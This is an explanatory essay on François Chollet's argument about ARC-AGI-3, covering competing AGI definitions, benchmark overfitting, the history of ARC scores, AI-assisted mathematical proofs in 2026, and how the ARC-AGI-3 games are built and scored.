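# François Chollet's case that ARC-AGI-3 will signal the arrival of AGI

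## What Chollet said when ARC-AGI-3 was released

ARC-AGI-3 is a test for artificial intelligence made up of 135 puzzle games. The player, a person or an AI model, gets no instructions or stated goal and has to learn by playing how each game works and what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds such tests, released the games on 25 March 2026. Ordinary people could solve them, while the leading commercial models scored below 1%. The foundation and its co-founder, the AI researcher François Chollet, took this gap as a sign that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as general as human intelligence, did not yet exist. Within two weeks the press was also describing the test as a way to tell when AGI had arrived, a different claim that Chollet had rejected for an earlier version of the test.

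### Chollet and the ARC tests

Chollet created Keras, a widely used programming library for building neural networks (Fast Company, *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*, 2026). His 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* proposed judging a system by how efficiently it learns new skills instead of by how well it performs a particular task. He released a set of puzzles with it. Chollet later founded the ARC Prize Foundation with Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier. Since 2024 the foundation has held a yearly competition with cash prizes for teams that publish their code, and the prize pool for 2026 was $2 million. The foundation also tests the big AI companies' models and publishes the scores.

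The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes three versions of the tests. In ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps that format but requires several steps of reasoning, so an average puzzle takes a person about 300 seconds instead of 30. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static puzzles with turn-based games in which the player must explore, settle on a goal and plan how to reach it.

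The foundation designs each version to test what it calls the "residual gap", the things people can learn but AI still cannot. It expects this gap to move as AI improves, and expects to need new tests when it does.

### Two definitions of AGI

Researchers and companies disagree about what AGI is. One common definition is a system that can do most of the economically valuable work that people do. On its web page *ARC-AGI Series*, the ARC Prize foundation grants that such a system is a useful goal but rejects the definition as a measure of intelligence, because skill depends heavily on prior knowledge and practice. A developer with enough training data can "buy" a high level of skill at a task such as bookkeeping, and the system may be no better at a task that nobody prepared it for.

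In its technical report, the foundation defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human would. Chollet's formal version from 2019 treats intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, accounting for its prior knowledge (priors), how much relevant experience it had, and how hard it was to generalise from that experience to the new task.

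A system can meet one of these definitions and fail the other. Suppose a company trains a model on examples of nearly every office job until the model does most of them well. That model would come close to meeting the economic definition. If it then needed a hundred times as much practice as a person to learn an unfamiliar card game, it would fail the foundation's definition, which requires both breadth (any skill) and efficiency (with no more experience than a person needs). Much of the confusion after the launch seems to have come from people forgetting the breadth requirement.

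### From the launch to the Semafor report

In its launch post, *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize reported that humans score 100% and frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, scores 0.26%. The human score means that at least two of the ten or so people who tried each game finished it, not that everyone did. ARC Prize credited its earlier tests with having predicted and tracked major advances in AI, from reasoning models to coding agents. It wrote that the new test pointed to the gap between AI that can follow instructions and AI that can explore, learn and adapt in unfamiliar situations. The post contains nothing about what a high score would mean.

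Chollet spent part of the day answering critics in a thread about *ARC-AGI-3* on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. Most of his comments concern method. He defended the scoring formula and pointed out that the foundation had tested about 500 people, a large fraction of them unemployed or under-employed, whereas many AI benchmarks use experts with doctorates as their baseline. He also set a condition for AGI, writing that such a system "doesn't need human intervention to adapt to a new task" and can make its own harness (the software around a model that passes it observations and sends its moves to the game) if it needs one.

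One commenter objected that the human testers could see the games while the models had to read them as data. Chollet joked, with a winking face, that the foundation could restrict testing to robots that come to its testing centre and play with a keyboard, mouse and screen. He added that this would be several orders of magnitude harder for current systems. The joke still shows that he saw the games as covering only some of what his human testers could do.

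Fast Company published an exclusive the same day, *This new benchmark could expose AI's biggest weakness* (2026). In it Chollet repeated his long-standing complaint that the field rewards models for what they have memorised rather than for how they handle new situations. He recalled a period when systems that could manage "PhD-level" tasks were failing at simple puzzles. He told the magazine that if the most advanced AI cannot do what a child can, that is "a big red flashing light" and a sign that researchers are missing something important. The reporter added, without attributing the claim to Chollet, that a high score on ARC-AGI-3 could serve as evidence of AGI.

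The launch event took place at the San Francisco headquarters of Y Combinator, a start-up investor. The foundation announced that the centrepiece would be a conversation between Chollet and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about measuring intelligence on the path to AGI. OpenAI had a direct interest in the subject because its GPT-5.4 was among the models that had just scored below 1%.

On 8 April, the news site Semafor ran a short item about a test that, by the foundation's account, "will warn when true artificial general intelligence arrives". It reported Chollet's view that existing benchmarks test knowledge more than reasoning, and his comment to Fast Company that any rapid improvement in scores would represent real progress toward AGI. Semafor thought such a signal could be useful because Nvidia's chief executive and the physicist who coined the term "AGI" had both recently said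 that AGI was already here.

A reader of this coverage could come away with three separate ideas about the test:

- A large gap between people and AI on the games shows that AGI is absent.
- A rapid rise in AI scores would be real progress toward AGI.
- A high score would mean that AGI has arrived.

Different people made these claims, and the case for each is different.

### That a gap shows AGI is absent

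The foundation made this claim explicitly more than once. While the games were still in development, it wrote on the web page ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* that "as long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI". On 14 April 2026, it released its records of how people had played the games and wrote more bluntly in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*: "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." Gregory Kamradt, the foundation's president, argued in an interview for *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, an article in the games newsletter Push to Talk, that AGI does not exist because people can do these problems and AI cannot. He liked the claim because it is falsifiable.

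Chollet's remarks at the launch support the same conclusion, if a little more cautiously. The models of March 2026 did not meet the condition he gave on Hacker News, which an AGI must meet. His red light in Fast Company is a sign that something is missing. That is a weaker claim than saying AGI has not arrived, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that AGI is already here.

The reasoning holds under the foundation's definition of AGI, which requires a system to be able to learn anything that people can learn, from about as much experience. A single family of tasks that people learn and AI does not is therefore enough to show that AI has not reached AGI, however narrow the family is. A test made only of odd little puzzle games can show this.

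There are two ways to dispute the conclusion. The simpler one is to define AGI differently. Someone who takes it to mean doing most paid work can accept every score on the leaderboard and still reject the conclusion. The other is to doubt that the scores measured what the models were able to learn. The foundation had given the models a very plain prompt and a bare interface, and commenters on Hacker News were complaining about both within hours of the launch. If a model fails because of how the tester presents the game, part of the gap on the chart comes from that presentation.

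### That a rapid rise would be real progress

Semafor attributed this claim to Chollet in paraphrase, so readers cannot tell what conditions, if any, he put on it. The claim fits what he had written before. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, one of the first models to reason at length before answering, achieved a breakthrough score on ARC-AGI-1. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a paper whose subtitle says that o3 is not AGI, quotes Chollet's conclusion at the time that ARC-AGI was a critical benchmark for detecting such breakthroughs.

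Knoop argued similarly on launch day, according to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), which summarises an interview with him. ARC-AGI-1 went unsolved for five years until reasoning models arrived. The models of November and December 2025 beat ARC-AGI-2, and the same models made coding agents practical. Based on this pattern, Knoop expected rising scores on ARC-AGI-3 to signal that agents could operate in open-ended domains they had not seen before. Two cases are weak support for a forecast, and the connection is drawn by the test's own makers. Still, the timing in both cases matches changes that users of the models noticed for themselves, especially in programming.

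Taken literally, the version in Semafor is too strong, for reasons given in the foundation's technical report. The foundation believed that frontier models had trained on large amounts of ARC-like material, "either incidentally or intentionally", and that this had raised their scores on the first two versions. A developer could do the same with ARC-AGI-3 by generating thousands of similar games and training a model on them. The foundation therefore promised to discount gains from direct targeting as far as it could, and it ruled out using scores on the 25 public games to measure progress toward AGI. So a rapid rise counts as progress only if the model was not specially prepared for the test and the games are new to it. Either Chollet or Semafor left these conditions out of the phrase "any rapid improvement".

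### That a high score would mean AGI has arrived

The press went further than the foundation. In the Fast Company exclusive, the reporter wrote that a high score "could serve as evidence" of AGI, but did not quote Chollet in support. The reporter relied on the economic definition of AGI, reasoning that agents must cope with unfamiliar situations to do most valuable work. This suggests that success on the games is necessary for AGI, but does not show that it is sufficient. Semafor used the stronger phrase "will warn". The closest statement in the technical report is that the foundation wanted the official leaderboard to help the public sense how close the best models are to human-level general intelligence.

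Lukas Donkers, the first game developer the foundation hired for the project, contradicted the reading of ARC-AGI-3 as an alarm for AGI. "If ARC-AGI-3 gets saturated, it doesn't mean we have AGI", he told Push to Talk. A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates one system from another. Donkers also affirmed the claim about the gap, saying that while the benchmark remains unsolved, one can be very confident that AGI is not here. The two statements are consistent because solving the benchmark can be necessary for AGI without being sufficient.

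Chollet had taken this position on the first version of the test in 2024. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* quotes a passage on o3 in which he praised ARC-AGI as a detector of breakthroughs, then warned that it is "not an acid test for AGI". The best evidence of his view of the third version from the weeks of its launch is a forecast he made on Y Combinator's Lightcone podcast, in the episode *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* (2026), released on 27 March. According to Summify's *François Chollet*, a summary of the conversation, he predicted AGI by 2030, at around the time of ARC-AGI-6 or 7. A summary is weaker evidence than his own words, but if he expected three or four more versions of the test before AGI, he can hardly have thought that beating ARC-AGI-3 would amount to it.

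The foundation is partly responsible for the misreading. On its page for ARC-AGI-3 during development, it described the benchmark as the first evaluation to measure "human-like intelligence in AI" and said that AGI could be declared once a system matches the learning efficiency of humans. In April it explained that an AI with a score of 100% would have beaten every level of every game at least as efficiently as the median human player. Anyone who combines these statements will conclude that a score of 100% is AGI, or close to it. But an AI could match people at learning 135 games without matching them at learning everything else. Kamradt skipped the same step in his interview. Within a few sentences, he went from "these problems", which people can do and AI cannot, to AI that can do "anything a human can", at which point, he said, "it's basically AGI".

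Knoop also had a criterion for the arrival of AGI, but his applied to the whole series of tests. As TBPN Digest reports it, the field can declare AGI when the foundation runs out of gaps to test. By launch day, work on a fourth version had begun and a fifth was planned, so he evidently did not expect the third to be the last.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 then rose nearly to the maximum in less than six months. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the new model had scored 99.9% on the hidden games used for commercial models under one test setup, and 62.7% under a plainer one. By mid-November, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all had models above 97%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. The foundation called Astra's result meaningful progress but declined to call the model AGI.

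## Chollet's argument that most benchmarks test knowledge more than reasoning

Semafor covered Chollet's complaint about other benchmarks in half a sentence. He first laid out the reasoning behind it in 2019, when he argued that a machine's skill at a task does not show whether it is intelligent. By 2026, he and the ARC Prize Foundation accepted that AI models could reason, but argued that the models reasoned well only in fields where they already had extensive knowledge.

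### Why skill at a task can mislead

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, drew on the history of computer chess. In the 1970s many researchers thought that playing chess well took the full range of rational thought, and that a program that could beat the best players would have to plan and learn much as people do. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by searching through huge numbers of possible moves. Researchers had learned how to build a chess program, but neither the program nor that knowledge was much use beyond similar board games.

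Chollet argued that people had applied to machines an inference that only works for humans. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, and can probably learn other things too. But a chess program may owe its skill entirely to its programmers, in which case the intelligence is theirs. This is also Chollet's answer to the old charge that critics of AI move the goalposts whenever a machine succeeds at something. He thought no particular task had ever been the right goalpost, except learning a broad range of new tasks.

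A developer can raise a system's skill without improving its ability to learn, either by building in knowledge of the task, as Deep Blue's programmers did, or by supplying more training data. Most people accept this about built-in knowledge, but a system that learns from data looks more like a mind. Chollet therefore gave an example of a learning system with almost no intelligence.

Chollet's example is a hashtable, a lookup table that stores inputs alongside outputs. An ordinary lookup table has answers only for the inputs already in it, but Chollet's version groups similar inputs together, so a new input gets the answer stored for the closest old one. A developer who wants it to play a video game can run the game as often as necessary, record millions of situations and store a good move for each. The table plays badly when it has few records, because the closest stored situation may differ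 from the current one in a way that matters, but it plays well once it has enough records that nearly every situation has a close match.

The developer can raise the table's skill as high as they like by adding data. But the table can generalise only through a fixed rule for deciding which situations are similar, and more data doesn't improve that rule. If the developer changes how the game works, the table keeps producing moves that suited the old game.

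Chollet thought that the deep learning systems of 2019 were closer to this table than their publicity suggested. OpenAI Five, a system for the team video game Dota 2, had beaten top human players after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play, but it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, players below champion level found reliable ways to beat it.

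Testing a system on many tasks does not solve the problem if the developers know the tasks beforehand, since they can prepare for each one. Human IQ tests have the same flaw when machines take them, because a programmer can study the types of question and write the solutions into the program. Chollet objected to treating measurements of skill as evidence of progress towards general intelligence. He accepted measuring skill where skill is all that anyone wants, as when someone buying a chess program needs to know only how well it plays.

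### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet's definition of intelligence as the efficient learning of new skills can be put as a rough formula. For each task in the range that a tester cares about, a system's intelligence is roughly:

skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The full formula averages this over all the tasks, giving more weight to those that people value. A system scores well if it starts with little relevant knowledge, practises little, and still becomes skilled at tasks that demand adaptation.

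Chollet defined the three less familiar terms using the length of computer programs, starting with the shortest program that can do the task well enough. The system's **priors** are the share of that program that the system in effect already contains before it starts practising. Irrelevant knowledge hardly counts, so a system loses little credit for having been trained on novels before it tries a puzzle about coloured squares.

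**Experience** is the useful information that the system receives during practice and that is new to it. If a fast learner masters a game in 10 rounds and a slow learner needs 100, all 100 rounds count as experience for the slow learner, but only the first 10 count for the fast learner.

**Generalisation difficulty** is the distance between practice and the test. It is measured by how much a programmer would have to add to or change in the shortest program that does perfectly in practice for it to pass the test. If the program needs no changes, the difficulty is zero.

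Chollet illustrated this with points on a line. A learner sees that the right answer is "false" at −0.75 and "true" at 0.15. The shortest rule that fits is that only positive numbers are true. This rule fails at the next point, −0.1, where the right answer is "true". A longer program that stored both earlier points and copied the answer from the nearer one would have got it right, because it kept information that the shortest rule discarded.

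The lookup table does badly on this definition because it needs a stored example for every part of the game, which amounts to enormous experience. And if the test situations are much like the stored ones, the test has hardly any generalisation difficulty. A person who reached the same level of play in an afternoon would have the same skill but far higher intelligence.

Nobody can apply the formula exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a job. Chollet wrote of approximating it, and he offered the puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 as a practical test built on the same principles. The hidden puzzles were new to both the AI systems and their developers, and each came with only a few examples. Solving them required only basic notions such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry, which he called core knowledge priors. Among the test's weaknesses, he listed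 that he had not measured how much generalisation the puzzles required or established that success on them predicted success at anything else.

Chollet did not claim that his definition of intelligence was the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, grants that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by the word reduces to it. An experienced doctor who has become slow to learn new things may still strike most people as highly intelligent. I think this objection does little to weaken the argument about benchmarks. Someone who rejects the definition can still accept that a high score reveals little about what a system could learn next, unless they know how the system achieved it.

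### From memory to reasoning that depends on knowledge

This argument applied easily to the language models of the early 2020s. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet described them as stores of millions of small programs absorbed from human writing. Given a prompt, a model fetches the matching program and runs it, a method he called "memorize, fetch, apply". In his view, this method could produce any level of skill at tasks with suitable training data, but it could not adapt to anything new.

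Chollet acknowledged in the same post that reasoning models did not fit the description. He thought that o3, unlike earlier models, could combine pieces of its existing knowledge into a new program for a new puzzle.

The argument therefore needed restating, and the foundation did so in its 2026 technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*. It wrote that reasoning models can automate work in any field that meets two conditions:

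- The underlying model knows enough about the field.
- The field provides an exact way of checking answers.

Programming is a good example, because models have been trained on a great deal of code and a computer can test a new program by running it. The foundation inferred that the models still depend on training for particular kinds of task, although they now learn chains of reasoning for those tasks as well as the answers.

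Semafor's phrase about knowledge and reasoning best fits this version of the argument. If a model gets high marks in a graduate physics exam, the marks reflect both its knowledge of physics and its ability to reason, and a tester cannot separate the two from the marks alone. If the argument's foundation is right, a model that knew less physics would also reason less well about physics. To measure reasoning without that help, a tester needs problems where specialist knowledge is of little use.

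*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) supports this claim with examples from the previous year. AI systems had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, earned a perfect score in the ICPC programming contest, and improved their scores on ARC-AGI-2. All three involve familiar kinds of problem with answers that a computer or a marker can check.

However, these successes alone don't show that models need both conditions. That would also require evidence that models fail where a condition is missing. AI companies have good reason to concentrate on fields where they can check answers, because they can train models cheaply and measure the results there. The models' strengths would cluster in those fields even if the same methods could work elsewhere with more effort.

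The foundation also wrote that human reasoning, unlike that of the models, is not bound by domain knowledge. It gave no evidence for this, and the statement is too strong. A chess master reasons better about chess than about tax law, and few people can follow a proof in number theory without years of study. A more defensible claim is that people can start with very little knowledge of a new field and quickly learn what they need. Unfamiliar games test this ability to learn more directly than exams do.

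### How a model can overfit a test without memorising its answers

A model overfits when it learns the details of its training examples instead of the general pattern, and then does badly on new examples. Benchmark designers usually guard against this by keeping the official questions secret. The foundation did this for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, and also made each puzzle different from the others, so a model could not simply memorise the solutions.

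Reasoning models made another route possible, which the foundation described in *ARC-AGI-3*. A developer asks a model to invent puzzles in the style of the public ones and solve them. A program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to the correct ones. Repeating this can produce millions of practice puzzles. If the hidden puzzles are similar enough to the public ones, some of the practice puzzles will closely resemble them, even though the developer has never seen the hidden set, and the model will need to adapt very little during the test. The model then works like Chollet's lookup table, except that it can cover much larger gaps between its examples.

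The foundation's main evidence that its first two tests had this problem came from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC puzzle files represent each colour as a number. The foundation's testers gave the model grids of numbers, with a prompt that mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. The model still wrote of "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, which matches the ARC colour code.

This is hard to explain unless the model's training data included ARC material, but it is weaker evidence that the model's score was inflated. The public puzzles had been online since 2019, and a model could have learned the colour code from them without practising on millions of imitations. Chollet and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell whether the overfitting was accidental or deliberate, or measure how much it had helped.

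The evidence from the prize competitions is firmer, because winners have to publish their methods. NVARC, the 2025 winner, made heavy use of artificially generated puzzles. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* reports that some 2024 entrants had also trained on large numbers of them. The paper treats such training as a sign that a system relies on skill instead of intelligence, and notes that the rules limited computing power during the test but not during training.

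Chollet had tried to prevent this in 2019. He advised benchmark designers to avoid tasks for which developers could generate new data at will, and he wrongly believed that his own puzzles were hard to mass-produce.

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) describes a slower way for the same problem to arise. Teams had run about 10,000 evaluations on ARC over four years of competitions. Entrants learn a little about the hidden puzzles from each score, because they can keep whatever changes raise it. ARC's creators said that so many evaluations suggested the test was now overfit.

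### Whether the earlier tests predicted advances

The foundation's best evidence that its tests measure something other benchmarks miss is the tests' track record. The foundation wrote in its technical report that ARC-AGI-1 was, at the time, the only benchmark to show precisely when frontier AI began to reason about new problems. It said the "capstone achievement" of the first two tests was signalling the advances of late 2024 to late 2025. The main scores were as follows.

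| Date | System | Test | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | ARC-AGI-1 | 0% | not given |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | ARC-AGI-1 | 5% | not given |
| December 2024 | o3 preview | ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% | $26 |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 172 times the computing power | ARC-AGI-1 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| April 2025 | o3 as released, medium setting | ARC-AGI-1 | 53% | not given |
| April 2025 | o3 as released, medium setting | ARC-AGI-2 | 2.9% | $2.52 |
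| November 2025 | NVARC, competition winner | ARC-AGI-2 | 24% | $0.20 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-2 | 31% | $0.81 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with software by the company Poetiq | ARC-AGI-2 | 54% | $31 |

OpenAI's models improved enormously between 2020 and 2024 but gained only five points. Then one new kind of model gained most of the remaining points at once, because of a change that the earlier improvements had not included.

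The o3 result may partly reflect training on ARC puzzles, though. OpenAI told the foundation that it had trained the model on 75% of the public training puzzles, and the foundation had not tested a version without that training. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the public release, which the foundation tested four months later, scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on medium. OpenAI had not directly trained this version on the puzzles. But the release was also a different model, with less computing power and extra tuning for chat, so the drop does not show how much the ARC training had contributed.

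The foundation could pay a person about $5 to solve one of these puzzles, while the o3 preview cost $26 at the lower setting and nearly a thousand times the human price at the higher one. Because Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency, this is also a large qualification, although he expected the costs to fall quickly.

High scores did not always require a reasoning model either. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, scored about 20% by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. In the post on o3, Chollet wrote that basic brute-force methods could score as high as 50%, and that a large ensemble of low-compute competition entries could by then score 81% on the private puzzles. These were specialised programs, so their results are not evidence about general-purpose models, but they do show that a high score is only informative if one knows what kind of system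 achieved it.

o3's score was an early sign of what would follow, though it gave outsiders no warning of o3 itself, because they learned of the model and its score on the same day. Chollet wrote in that post that people should plan for such capabilities to become competitive with human work fairly soon. By the end of 2025, coding agents had reached that level in a good deal of programming. He based his forecast on both the score and his own judgment of what it meant.

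Chollet's most impressive prediction was that making models bigger and training them on more data would not produce systems able to handle new problems. The technical report says most AGI research relied on this approach from 2019 to 2024, and the low scores on ARC-AGI-1 supported him for as long as the approach lasted. The foundation reported that in March 2026 the latest base models, without added reasoning, still did poorly on that test. Chollet (2025) put the general point more strongly in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, saying that such training had "plateaued on true generalization".

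Chollet was less accurate about what a solution would mean. In 2019 he suggested that a program that solved his puzzles at a human level could learn from a handful of demonstrations to do a wide range of tasks that normally require human-level fluid intelligence. When o3 came close to human scores five years later, he wrote that it still failed at some very easy tasks and was not AGI. He had, however, called his original claim "highly speculative" and compared it to the hopes researchers once had for chess.

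His forecasts about the next test were better. He expected o3 to score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2, and the released version of o3 scored under 3%. Scores rose within the year, and by the spring of 2026 the foundation was citing progress on ARC-AGI-2 as confirmation that modern models "excel at reasoning". But it also believed that models had overfitted the test, which limited how much that progress could show.

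### The mathematical proofs of 2026

The results hardest to reconcile with Chollet's argument come from mathematics, which the ARC tests barely cover. Fortune (2026) dates these results from mid-2025, when AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Those problems were new, but they were written for talented teenagers by people who knew the answers. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős in combinatorial geometry that mathematicians had failed to settle for 80 years.

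That September, OpenAI announced that its internal model had solved a larger problem, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* noted that this was only the second time anyone had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Rumours about the proof's origins had circulated among mathematicians before the announcement, and OpenAI denied all the allegations. It released more than 300 further results around the start of October.

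In November AI systems helped produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the zeros of a function closely linked to the prime numbers. That summer, Anthropic's model Claude had tried and failed to prove it. Anthropic reported that the attempt had still raised the proven minimum share of zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%.

It would be very strange to call this recall, because there was no proof of the Riemann hypothesis, or anything close enough to one, for a model to retrieve. By Chollet's own 2019 standard, the solution was new to both the system and its developers. Anyone who took the complaint about benchmarks to mean that AI only repeats what it has read should have dropped that view by November, if not well before.

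The foundation's position in 2026 was more careful than that, and a defender can reasonably reply that the proofs came from the kind of field where the foundation expected AI to do well. Mathematics meets both of the foundation's conditions, because models can draw on centuries of published work and a computer can check a formal proof line by line. The technical report also predicted that companies would use reasoning models to produce new scientific knowledge, and cited a result in quantum physics as an early example.

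Accounts of the results give this reply some support. Anthropic said Claude's work on the zeros drew on decades of research by mathematicians. Frank (2026), in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, pointed out that in the results he discussed, people had given the AI systems the problems and the history of earlier attempts. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) concluded that human researchers still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies.

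I doubt the reply supports the argument as much as a defender would like. Automatic checking can confirm that a system's proof is correct, but someone or something still has to find the proof. Human mathematicians can check proofs too, and they had known the literature on the Riemann hypothesis for generations without settling it. They also depend on knowledge of their field, so if needing that knowledge meant a system was not reasoning, they would not be reasoning either.

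The claim also risks being circular, because the foundation gave no independent measure of how much knowledge of a field is "sufficient". One can always explain a model's success by saying it knew enough, or its failure by saying it didn't. Only success in a field with little existing knowledge or no exact way to check answers could disprove the claim. Mathematics has both extensive knowledge and exact ways to check answers, so proving a theorem, however impressive, cannot disprove it.

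The foundation's claims about the limits of AI were riskier. In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues wrote that machines that could adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" remained "firmly within the realm of science fiction". In its technical report that spring, the foundation described such machines as "still well outside our reach". It did not define a paradigm shift, so it is unclear whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would count.

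A machine that settles a famous question might not bring about a paradigm shift, partly because mathematicians value more than the truth of a theorem. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes Bill Thurston as saying that the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding, not theorems by themselves. Bessis, who wrote before the autumn results, gives the example of the theorem he ranks as his own second best, which is "shockingly easy to prove" once the preliminaries are in place. On this view, a proof would be a paradigm shift only if it gave mathematicians a new way of thinking.

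That defence is reasonable, but it leaves the foundation claiming much less than most readers would have understood by "well outside our reach" in the spring. Few would have guessed that the phrase allowed for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis the same year. Physics may provide a better test, since no proof checker can establish that a theory describes the real world. VentureBeat's list of AI-assisted results from November also includes a candidate framework for quantising gravity. If physicists came to accept it, the foundation would find it very hard to deny that AI had contributed to a paradigm shift.

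In November 2026 ARC Prize still stated on its website that "only humans are capable of open-ended innovation and discovery". AI had plainly made discoveries by the end of that autumn, so the claim is plausible only if it depends mainly on the word "open-ended". People still chose the problems and suggested how to begin, at least in the cases that VentureBeat described.

The proofs do not affect Chollet's argument about efficiency, because a proof shows what a system achieved but not how much knowledge and practice it needed. To measure efficiency, a tester would have to give the system an unfamiliar task with almost no information and count how many steps it took to learn. The foundation built ARC-AGI-3 to do this.

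## How ARC-AGI-3 measures the gap between people and AI

ARC-AGI-3 measures Chollet's idea of efficient learning by counting moves. A player tries to finish a game it has never seen, and the foundation compares the number of moves it makes with the number that people needed. Learning also takes time and computing power and involves the risk of losing. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation called combining all of these into a single count of moves an "opinionated decision". How useful the comparison is depends a good deal on which people supplied the human figure and how the scoring formula uses it. Critics objected to both on the day of the launch.

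### One game as a player meets it

BP35 is one of the 25 public games. The foundation gives its games four-character codes and doesn't publish their longer names, because a name might reveal the goal. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. The games use up to seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell. Each game offers some of these, and the player knows which ones are available but not what they do. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help and there is no penalty for taking time to think.

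*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the game's rules. Pressing left moves a figure one cell to the left, unless a solid block is in the way. When gravity points upwards, the figure rises whenever the cell above it is clear. Clicking on a green support removes it. Someone who has worked out the last two rules can see that removing the correct support might let the figure rise.

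Players find such rules by trying things. Liu and colleagues paid people to play the public games while thinking aloud, and collected 144 successful playthroughs from 64 of them. One BP35 player thought an object was a teleporting pipe like those in the Mario games, tried to use it, and dropped the idea after seeing the result. In TU93, a maze-like game, a player guessed that a green endpoint was the goal and headed for it before anything confirmed the guess. Players often got by with a rough version of a rule. Another TU93 player noticed that an enemy followed their path and planned to lead it on a detour, without working out how far behind it would be.

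BP35 has nine levels. The first level of any ARC-AGI-3 game is an easy tutorial, and later levels add rules or combine earlier ones in new ways. Liu and colleagues counted 354 rules in the 25 public games, about 14 per game. A player who gets stuck can start again, but only from the beginning of the current level. The reset counts as a move, according to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve ARC-AGI-3?* (2026).

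ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes three other early games, which look quite different. In LS20, the player carries a symbol around a map and must transform it to match a target. Players match patterns that sometimes overlap in FT09, and in VC33 they shift volume between objects until the objects reach set heights.

The designers wanted players to need only core knowledge priors, which for these games also include simple physics and the notion that some things act with a purpose. They banned numbers, letters, recognisable pictures and cultural conventions such as green meaning "go". The player who headed for the green endpoint in TU93 may have relied on that convention, or may have been guided by the endpoint's position in the maze.

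### Keeping out familiarity and luck

A game measures learning only if players cannot win with what they already know or by pressing keys at random. To check that its games differed, the foundation asked whether one program could solve two of them and still be at least 50% shorter than the two separate solutions combined. For example, if each game takes a 200-line program to solve, but one program of 200 lines or fewer can solve both, then a player who has learned one game has largely learned the other, and the foundation treats the pair as too similar. Chollet's 2019 definitions similarly use program length to measure how much a learner already knows.

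The foundation also wanted its games to be unlike existing video games, but it seems to have had less success with this. Liu and colleagues found that human players compared a game with something outside it in 37 of the 144 playthroughs, and AI agents did so almost as often. One agent related the public game LF52 to peg solitaire, and another treated FT09 as a form of Lights Out, an electronic puzzle from the 1990s. Such comparisons can mislead, as the Mario one did, but a model trained on a lot of text about peg solitaire may start a game like LF52 with useful knowledge, which is a prior under Chollet's definition.

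ARC Prize ran a preview in the summer of 2025 with three public and three hidden games, and concluded that some of them were too easy to beat by random search. The winning entry, StochasticGoose, learned to predict which actions would change the screen and explored mostly by chance. It scored 12.58% and used 255,964 moves.

For the full release, the foundation's software played each game at random for up to 50,000 moves to catch levels that a player could beat by accident. It then played for a million moves to confirm that random play beat no level beyond the tutorial. The foundation also mapped levels as networks, in which each point is a state of the game and each link is a move between states. The software can use such a map to calculate a random player's chance of winning, or a limit on that chance if the network is too large to explore fully. A level passed only if random play won no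 more than once in 10,000 attempts. The standard for tutorials was evidently looser, because a random player wins the first level of LS20 once in 355 attempts.

The foundation keeps most of the games secret. It tests commercial models on 55 semi-private games, which it sends to outside companies' servers, and reserves 55 fully private games for the prize competition. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one, whereas ARC-AGI-3 has more than four private games for every public one. The foundation made this change because it believed models had overfitted its first two tests. To show how little a public score proves, it released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

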